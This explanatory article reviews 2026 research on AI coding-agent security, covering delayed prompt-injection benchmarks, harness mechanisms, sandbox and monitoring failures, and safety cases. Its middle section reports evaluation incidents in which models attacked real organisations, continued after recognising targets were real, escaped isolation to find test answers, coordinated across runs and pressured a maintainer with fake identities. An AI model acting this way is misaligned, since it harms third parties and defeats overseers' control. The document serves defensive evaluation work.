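*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of delayed attack with 328 cases built from 79 basic designs. In one kind of attack, a tool returns text containing a hidden instruction, and the harness saves it to memory. Later, the user asks for help with a routine software release. The agent reads its memory and takes an action the user never authorised. The user's request is harmless, and the original text may no longer be in the model's input.

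The hostile material persists in one of seven ways. The most common are skills (84 cases), memory (72) and MCP tools (70). In another 36 cases, something in the agent's memory becomes part of a skill. The rest involve work passed to a second agent (30), summaries of earlier sessions (30) and shared documents (6).

Zhang and colleagues recorded how far the attack progressed in each run, using files, tool records and a decoy server that logged any data it received. They ignored any claims in the model's output. They then gave each run a containment score, which is 100 if the agent never touches the hostile material and 0 if the whole attack succeeds. The score is 40 if the material persists and the agent uses it again later but attempts nothing harmful.

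They tested seven products:

| Product and model | Attack success rate | Containment score | Cases counted in the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 58.7 | 316 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0% | 62.3 | 328 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 55.4 | 327 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 8.9% | 43.3 | 202 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10.1% | 48.4 | 258 |
| Hermes Agent, Kimi K3 | 10.8% | 44.5 | 296 |
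| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 48.7 | 328 |

Claude Code had the lowest attack success rate, but Codex had the highest containment score because it tended to stop attacks earlier. Against hostile skills, Codex was the weakest of the seven agents and Claude Code was the strongest, so a company that relies heavily on skills might reasonably ignore the overall ranking.

The attack success rate varied with both the model and the harness. In Claude Code, it ranged from 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3% with MiniMax M2.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a meaningful safety claim has to cover a particular model in a particular harness.

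Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The researchers ran each case once per product, and many cases are variations on the same design. Conditions also differed between products. For example, the researchers disabled shell commands in 688 of the 690 Gemini CLI stages. They set every product to its most permissive automatic mode, so nobody had a chance to refuse an action. The results therefore don't show how often the attacks would succeed under default settings.

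### What an isolated container leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. They used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared the same 279 cases under each condition:

| Change to the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| A harmless version replaced the hostile material | 0.4% |
| Nothing hostile persisted to the later stage | 2.5% |
| The researchers cleaned up the stored material before the later request | 1.8% |
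| An unrelated task replaced the later request | 0.0% |

A benchmark that gives an agent one task in a fresh container and then discards the container has much the same effect as blocking persistence. If its designers tested this agent with the same hostile material, they could see almost no successful attacks and conclude that the agent was safe, even though it would still be vulnerable in a second session. The size of this error depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate of successful attacks even in the full test.

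HarnessSafe includes the later session, and the final step of its delayed attacks begins when an agent receives another task. It does not include the other programs on a developer's computer, and none of its seven groups tests an outside program that watches the project's files.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes a July 2026 finding that programs outside a sandbox may act on files an agent writes inside it.

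Suppose an agent in a container writes a settings file for a code editor. The container has no editor, so nothing reads the file. A checker that looks for stolen data or deleted documents finds neither, and the agent passes. On a laptop where an editor has the same folder open, the file might start a program. Repeating the container test would not reveal this difference, because the agent does the same thing in both places.

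A checker could instead count the new file as a failure. Its designers would then need to know which files the programs on a user's computer react to, and these files vary between computers. They would also need to distinguish hostile changes from useful ones, because developers often ask agents to write settings and hooks.

DTap's simulated Macs, which run planted start-up files, come closer to a real computer. A similar test of a file watcher would have to include the watcher itself, with the access it has on a user's machine. The same applies to control evaluations. If a model deliberately wrote a file to make another program run a command, a container without that program would show only that the file had changed.

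## When the test environment was connected to the real internet

Evaluators need to know which connections a test had to compare it with a product. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had acted on real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had thought its environments were offline, and OpenAI had thought its isolation would hold. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access but had not expected them to use it against real people.

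These evaluations measured how well models can attack computers, so the testers switched off the filters that block this work in released products. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, though they are better evidence of how well three experienced organisations understood their own tests.

### Four incidents in supposedly offline tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Another company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding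 between the two companies had left them connected. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did on the real internet | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
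|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took user data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
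| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The prompts also left out which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models had a false description of their environment. When real security scanners installed Mythos 5's package, for example, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Anyone who relied on the same description to interpret the results would also have misunderstood the test.

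In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most of the reruns.

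Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the false description of the environment doesn't fully explain what the models did, so correcting the description would not have been enough.

### What the transcript scans missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found the first three incidents within a day. To save time, it used an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained the fourth incident.

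Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second scan is much stronger evidence than the first. Its success with the four known incidents suggests that it can detect others like them, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. A different kind of incident might leave fewer traces for the scan's first stage to find, or seem harmless to the model used in its second stage.

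Evaluators also can't count on the victims to alert them. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

Environments other than Irregular's also had errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had no reliable process for checking it.

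### Failed isolation at OpenAI

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as highly isolated. The only network access was for installing software packages through an internal service. The models nevertheless reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had trusted the package service to do one limited job, but the service had its own internet access and many supposedly isolated runs could reach it. Agents working on separate tasks also exchanged messages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them.

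An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of this in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, including internet access that the rules did not allow. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, and the intrusion followed within days.

The test itself may have encouraged the models to look elsewhere. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

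### Deliberate access at the UK institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

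AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

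No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, but the institute had misjudged what agents would do with an internet connection they were allowed to use. It had accepted the risk of allowing this access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's permitted scope. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents that had the instructions they needed acted the same way.

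Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The internet had become an input channel between runs. Starting each run in a fresh container would not have closed that channel, because the messages were stored outside the container.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together different failures. He distinguished the escape at OpenAI and the deliberate access at AISI from the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." The dates mostly support him. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July,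 three days after the behaviour began, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

### Smaller incidents on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have
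- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
- getting round limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and left out names and many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

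In September, Anthropic judged the more serious behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are mild enough to fit that judgement. But they come from internal use as well as evaluations, so agents were also overstepping limits outside tests.

### New rules for internet access

Anthropic's first set of rules, published on 31 August, applies to its own cyber evaluations and to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model being tested. Evaluators must verify this isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution and, under close human supervision, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox.

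The rules also change what evaluators tell the model. A prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

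Anthropic still allowed exceptions where it and the evaluators could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. Less than six weeks later, on 9 October, it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*.

AISI chose to restrict internet access rather than remove it entirely. It is giving its cyber tests the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had, and it now requires a positive justification for internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

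OpenAI tightened its rules in stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new network controls designed so that one compromised service would not be enough to give an agent internet access. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

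A month later, on 20 September, a configuration error let another OpenAI model get online during training. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing this kind of training.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without live web access. According to Constantin, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, and they found flaws, including ways out of virtual machines. They found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to find unknown flaws. Complete isolation is not yet possible, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

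OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training is done offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Unlike the July environment, this arrangement accounts for the possibility that the isolation will fail.

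### Safer tests that resemble deployment less

Many customers' agents use the live web, so an offline test leaves out that channel. OpenAI acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models. An offline test may also underestimate what a model can do, which is why AISI allowed internet access. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

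OpenAI's substitute for the live internet is a cached copy of the web that models can browse and search. Evaluators could add hostile text to a saved page, but the page can't react as a live site would. Evaluators testing whether an agent submits a sensitive form, for instance, would need a stand-in server to receive the form and a checker to record the submission. Simulated services such as DTap's provide this for a limited set of sites.

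Anthropic has also used a language model to simulate the results of every tool call. The agent can then seem to reach any service without contacting a real one, though the simulated results may contain mistakes that reveal the simulation. Restarting a model from the middle of a real transcript partly avoids this problem, because everything the model has read up to that point came from real systems. This method requires a transcript of a real incident.

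Even a more realistic simulation might not show how a model would treat real systems. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had mistakenly stated the same thing during the original incident. The 30% figure could therefore reflect a willingness to cause harm or a correct judgement that no harm was possible, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world.

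*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem for software that AI agents write. Evaluators test software under assumptions about the environment it will run in, and even a formal proof shows only that the software meets its stated requirements under those assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the "model gap", and argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that it is closed. They recommend keeping important assumptions explicit, monitoring them, and using evidence from deployment to revise the tests.

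Anthropic has made one such revision. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its scope. It now includes a deliberately misconfigured exercise of this kind in its tests before each release, and it expects that other gaps remain.

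## Whether test results carry over to products

Every test result depends on conditions, whether or not the testers write them down. A safety claim about an agent is easier to check if it includes them:

> If this model runs in this harness with these settings, and this adversary can reach it only through these channels, then this kind of harm happens at most this often.

Suppose a vendor claims that hostile material makes its coding agent leak a password at most 0.1% of the time. This claim would need the same five conditions as any real one.

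| Condition | What the vendor tested | A change that breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 3 | The vendor switches to version 4 |
| Harness | Release 2.1 | An update adds a link handler |
| Settings | Network isolation on, automatic approval off | A user turns on automatic approval |
| Channels | Project files and web pages | A user installs an MCP server |
| Adversary | An outsider who can edit those files and pages, with one attempt | The outsider tries 100 times, or persuades the user to paste in a prompt |

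A broken condition doesn't make the product unsafe, but the vendor then needs a new test or a reason why the change doesn't matter.

### Scope and assumptions

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power record these conditions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope describes the system, its intended deployment and the assumptions behind the argument. It also states which later changes the case already allows for and which require an update.

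A safety case treats a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so an untested channel counts against the product until somebody explains why it is acceptable. This rule is demanding for agents because people use them for open-ended work. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write narrower cases for specific applications. The invented vendor could make one claim about the agent as installed and another about the agent with a browser extension.

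In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer found no faults at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." A benchmark score alone has the same weakness, because zero successful attacks is useful evidence but does not explain why the next attack should fail.

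A safety case does not guarantee safety either. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### When 5% of the input is untested

Suppose the invented vendor finds that the tested channels carry 95% of the untrusted material its agent receives. On those channels, hostile material causes a leak 0.1% of the time. Nobody has tested the channels that carry the other 5%, so their failure rate, $x$, could be anything from 0 to 1. If hostile material arrives through each channel in the same proportions as other material, the overall failure rate is

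$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05x = 0.00095 + 0.05x.$$

The overall failure rate is about 0.1% if the untested channels never fail and about 5.1% if they always do. The highest possible rate is more than 50 times the lowest, even though the test covered nearly all the input.

Making the model more resistant on the tested channels would barely change the upper figure. Even if the failure rate on those channels fell to zero, the overall rate could still be 5%. If the test covered 99% of the input and the failure rate stayed at 0.1%, the upper figure would fall to about 1.1%.

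These averages assume that attackers do not choose their channel. An attacker who can choose will use the one that works best, so the relevant success rate is the highest on any channel, $\max(0.001, x)$. If $x$ is 20%, the overall average is about 1.1%, but the attacker succeeds 20% of the time, however little ordinary material the weak channel carries.

Not every attacker can use every channel. Anyone with an email address can send a calendar invitation, but changing a private project's files requires access to the project. The adversary condition determines which channels to include when looking for the worst one.

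### One model in six harnesses

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the settings condition matters. They identified ten security mechanisms in coding harnesses and tested nine, leaving out audit logs because these only record what happened. Each mechanism had its own set of two to four tasks, for a total of 23. They used GLM-5.2 as the acting model in all 2,500 trials. The six harnesses were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code.

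Where a harness allowed it, the researchers ran the same tasks with the mechanism off and on, keeping other security settings fixed. They measured the share of attack checks that succeeded and the share of checks on the requested work that the agent passed.

| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Requested work, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
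| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project trust check | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
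| Prompt injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval is the only mechanism in the table that removes a safeguard. With it on, attack success was between 86.7% and 100% in every harness. With it off, a second AI model reviewed permission requests, and attack success ranged from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI, even though every harness used the same acting model and the same reviewer. The average of 29.2% is therefore a poor guide to any particular harness. It also doesn't show how well a person would have reviewed the requests.

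Five of the six attack checks for automatic approval came from one task, Job Scheduler Backoff. Attack success rose in all six harnesses, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size could have been very different with another task.

Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also reduced the share of requested work completed by 24.5 percentage points. Almost all of that drop was in work that needed a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install packages from an online registry, and the installation also triggered a transfer of data to the attacker. Isolation blocked the registry, so the transfer never started. A customer who allowed access to the registry to get the work done would no longer be using the setting that Zhu and colleagues tested.

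For the project trust check, "on" meant that the harness treated the project as untrusted. Gemini CLI then refused to start, so no attacks succeeded and no work was done. The other four harnesses completed all the requested work, and attack success across them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. In each of the four, 30 or 31 of the 60 attack checks still succeeded, which suggests that the trust check closed the same routes in each harness and left the same ones open.

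MCP permissions limit which tools an agent can use. They reduced attack success from 100% to 48.3% in Codex CLI but only from 81.7% to 66.7% in Claude Code. Some of the permitted tools could still change protected data.

Settings with similar names can also have very different effects. Limits on file locations stopped every attack in Codex CLI and gptme, but made almost no difference in Qwen Code and none in Claude Code, where attack success stayed at 97.5%. A buyer therefore can't tell from a safety claim that mentions only "restricted file access" whether the restriction stops attacks.

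Each mechanism in the experiment had its own tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank the mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues warn that using another model could change both the attack rates and the effect of each setting. Attack rates did differ between models in the HarnessSafe tests.

*AgentS4D* (2026) can better separate the two influences because it runs the same 328 cases on all 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models. However, it runs each case only once per combination, and software answers the permission prompts.

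Customers may not have the settings that were tested. Zhu and colleagues looked for the ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 instances, 109 of which were off by default. For closed-source products, they couldn't establish the status of 69 of 130 possible instances. A buyer of such a product may be unable to tell whether a published result applies to it.

### What the tests counted

Tests that omit tools and stored data can make an agent look safer than it is. In *ASEval* (2026), the average rate of security failures rose from 22.9% to 47.4% when the tests went beyond single text inputs to include tools, stored data and several rounds of interaction. For the safest agent, which used GPT-5.4, it rose from 4.2% to 15.2%. The wider tests may also have contained better attacks, so the added channels may not explain the whole increase.

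There is less evidence about the effect of replacing real tools with simulated ones. *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) presents a benchmark that can run tools against real services or simulate them. It lists 32 types of failure under real execution and 16 under simulation. These numbers count the combinations that its classification allows, not observed failures, so they don't show that simulation hides half of all failures.

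The classification has six basic failures, such as omitting a necessary tool or using an unnecessary one. One of the six, calling no tool at all, can only occur alone. The other five can occur alone or together in 31 ways, for a total of 32. Without one of those five, the total would be 16. The missing failure is probably a fault while a tool is running, because the simulation has no network errors.

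In Fu and colleagues' tests, these faults affected 6.9% of runs without an attack and 15.4% of runs with one. A simulation without network errors can't show how an agent responds to a failed connection, for example by trying a riskier tool. But Fu and colleagues ran their attacks on only one model, GLM4-Flash, and did not compare attack success between real and simulated tools. A developer therefore can't use their figures to work out how much to adjust a result from a simulation.

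A scoring error can spoil a result even if the test environment is realistic. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, two researchers audited their own experiment on poisoned MCP tool information. Their scoring program could record a successful attack only in runs labelled as poisoned. If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the program could count this as harmless in a clean run but as a successful attack in a poisoned one.

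The researchers then rescored the results without using the labels. Of 70 cases that the program had classed as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, 58 were authorised, harmless work. Three real transfers of protected data remained, all in poisoned runs. The tools were local imitations and the four models were small, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such attacks succeed against current products.

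The audit also found that the experiment provided far less evidence than its size suggested. The 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 distinct requests, based on 15 scenarios. The models always gave the same output to the same request, so the repeats added no information about their behaviour. In 84 of the 180 cases, a technical problem made the result impossible to interpret, so those cases are not evidence that the agent resisted.

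Some of the planned attack text never reached the models, and neither did the planned defences, even though the experiment's records listed both and the researchers' frozen code had passed its software tests. A reader therefore needs evidence that an attack arrived through a channel, as well as a statement that the test included it. As a further check, the researchers recommend keeping an agent's recorded behaviour the same, changing only the label and seeing whether the score changes.

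Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested three agents with simulated users and found that the AI judges sometimes misinterpreted the agents' behaviour. Some agents also behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation. Agents often completed a task but mishandled data along the way, for example by sending information to the wrong person, which a score for completed tasks would not have shown.

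### 0.1% and 24 out of 25

Two figures that Anthropic published in the same article seem hard to reconcile. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded. In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. At the benchmark rate, the expected number of successes in 25 runs would have been about 0.025.

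The benchmark contains 4,700 prompt injections selected from a public competition and aimed at 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). The phishing exercise repeated a single prompt that had already deceived an employee, so its 96% success rate shows how reliably that prompt worked, but not what share of phishing prompts would work.

The phishing prompt also came from the user, and Anthropic says that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. But an attacker must first persuade someone to run the prompt, and the 96% success rate doesn't account for this step. If one in 20 employees ran it, about 4.8% of the emails would succeed.

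The model may have differed too. Anthropic does not name the one in the phishing exercise, so it may not have been Opus 4.7.

The phishing exercise still disproves the claim that Claude's own judgement will protect credentials no matter who wrote the instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to break agents during a two-week live deployment, notes that one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The exercise can't show how often such attacks succeed overall, and the benchmark can't rule out a prompt that works nearly every time.

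Results for one model can vary just as widely between types of work. According to *AI agent governance* (2026), by the software vendor WorkOS, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Neither test used additional safeguards. The tasks and attacks probably differed between the two environments, although WorkOS says that only the available actions changed. In either case, the coding result would have been a poor guide to the other environment.

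Separate results for each type of work are more useful to a buyer than a single score. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic published four sets of prompt injection results for Opus 4.8, covering tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI published one set for GPT-5.5, a single score for connectors tested against known attacks.

### Limits that apply to every channel

An old test result can still be useful after an agent gains a new channel, because some limits in the environment hold regardless of what the agent has read. Keeping the credentials in the phishing exercise out of Claude's reach is one such limit.

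This is the best argument against requiring a full new set of attacks for every channel. In the invented example, a limit that keeps passwords away from the agent would reduce $x$ to zero for password leaks, even on untested channels. Testers can check such a limit directly by trying to open the protected file, without guessing which wording an attacker might use.

Claims about a model's judgement are harder to extend from tests to products. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that a model's safety training does not reliably transfer once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, only 2 of 240 attack checks across six harnesses succeeded with network isolation, both in gptme.

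A limit in the environment can still fail to protect what its designers meant to protect. For example, Claude Cowork's virtual machine can connect only to approved internet addresses, including one of Anthropic's that the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Cowork checked the destination address but not whose account would receive the data.

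The sandbox worked as designed, because the data went to an approved address. A test that tried only forbidden addresses would have missed the problem. Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the company's services only if they carry the user's own session credentials. It now advises developers to treat approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

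Anthropic also found that the widely used virtual machine and sandbox software it relied on had held up, while the filter it had written itself had failed. This is a reason to scrutinize a new, custom limit more than an established one, even if both have passed the same test.

A limit must also cover every route that matters to the claim, but neither Codex's sandbox nor Cowork's virtual machine covers local MCP servers. Krentsel and colleagues add that assumptions can become false as software, hardware and operating procedures change. A vendor's test of an earlier setup might have been correct when published but no longer apply.

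If a Cowork user adds a calendar connector, the claim that code in the virtual machine can read only the shared folders may still hold, because the connector does not change which folders that code can see. But new evidence is needed to show that nothing in those folders can leave the computer, since an agent that can create calendar invitations may be able to put a file's contents in one.

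## How evaluators could list the input channels

A vendor that adds a calendar connector to its agent needs to know which channels the agent already had before it can work out which old test results still apply. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published several sets of categories that could help evaluators list these channels. Most of them created their categories to sort attacks or research papers, so applying the categories to a product takes some judgement.

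### Four ways to sort channels

Zhu and colleagues sort attacks by the resource an adversary controls. This is useful for designing tests, because each of their six categories corresponds to something a tester can plant. Hostile text in a README and hostile text in a tool's description belong to different categories, even though both reach the model as text. But the categories don't account for how the material reaches the agent.

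Chen and colleagues sort by the trust boundary that an attack crosses. They distinguish seven boundaries:

- between the user and the agent
- between outside content and the agent
- between the model's plan and its execution
- between the agent and its tools
- between a running tool and the computer it runs on
- between memory and later sessions
- between the supply chain and the organisation that relies on it

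One attack can cross several of these. In Chen and colleagues' opening example, a developer asks an agent to summarise a project's reported issues, and one issue contains hidden instructions to steal the developer's cloud credentials. The instructions enter as outside content, the harness turns the resulting plan into commands, and the commands read files on the developer's computer. An evaluator who recorded only the first crossing would miss later points where the harness could have stopped the theft.

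Chen and colleagues separately list nine resources that an agent may affect, including files, browser sessions, credentials and physical devices. This list may be more useful for a control evaluation than the boundaries, because an adversarial model is already inside the product and doesn't need a way in.

Evaluators could also go through the product's life phase by phase. Chen and colleagues use six phases: specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment and operation. They separate deployment from operation because someone may install a tool once and then run it for many sessions while its permissions change.

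Acharya and Gupta apply the same idea to a single MCP connection, which they divide into initialisation, discovery, operation and termination. Tool descriptions reach the agent during discovery, and tool results reach it during operation. An evaluator who listed only those two channels would miss four others. In the version of MCP they describe, a server can also supply read-only data, supply ready-made prompts, ask the harness to run the model, and ask it to put a question to the user.

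The last approach is to ask whether input arrives before or after the user has consented to anything. Anthropic drew this distinction after the three weaknesses that took effect before Claude Code's trust prompt. It therefore advises treating opening a project, loading settings and local network listeners (programs that wait for connections from other software on the same computer) like requests from the internet. Anthropic reasons that such input seems safe because it feels local, although a stranger may have written it.

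A weakness in the personal AI assistant OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) supports the advice about listeners. According to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, a malicious web page could connect to OpenClaw's local listener and change the assistant's settings, so anyone who could get a user to open the page could reach the assistant. MITRE does not describe the vendor's fix.

Sorting input channels by user consent picks out those that a prompt injection test is likely to miss. It helps less with input that changes after the user has agreed, such as the behaviour of a remote tool.

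### What outsiders could establish about 40 harnesses

Whichever categories evaluators choose, they need evidence about the product. An outsider listing input channels would have to rely on much the same material that Zhu and colleagues used to catalogue security mechanisms.

They searched for coding agents on GitHub (46 records), in vendors' material (17), and in security disclosures and CVE records (12). Merging duplicates left 56 products. They then excluded 16, using criteria such as popularity, recent maintenance and whether public material was good enough to assess the product. This may have removed the most poorly documented products before the rating began.

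For the remaining 40, the researchers saved official documentation, README files and command-line reference material, with a cut-off date of 31 August 2026. They also collected source code for the products they classed as open source. For Claude Code, they used an unofficial copy of the code recovered from a published software package. They recorded each document's source, retrieval time and digital fingerprint so that others could check which version they used.

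Three researchers labelled the security features of eight varied products and then extended the labels to the other 32. They and a fourth researcher merged the resulting 44 labels into ten mechanisms.

Two other researchers and three AI models then rated each of the 400 combinations of mechanism and product as always on, on by default, available but off, absent or unknown. The models had to cite specific lines for every rating except "unknown", and a program checked that the cited lines existed. A rating became final if at least three of the five raters chose it. The two human raters and a third researcher settled the 18 cases without a majority.

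The final rating was "unknown" for 69 of 130 combinations in closed-source products (53%) and 43 of 270 in open-source products (16%). "Unknown" means the evidence was missing or contradictory, so the mechanism may well exist. Prompt injection filters were rated "unknown" for all 13 closed-source products and for 10 of the 27 open-source products, so access to source code did not always settle whether a filter existed.

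These figures may understate how much was unclear to human readers. At least one of the two human raters chose "unknown" in 208 of the 400 combinations, but only 112 of the final ratings were "unknown". Three votes were enough to settle a rating, so the three models' votes could settle it even if both people were unsure.

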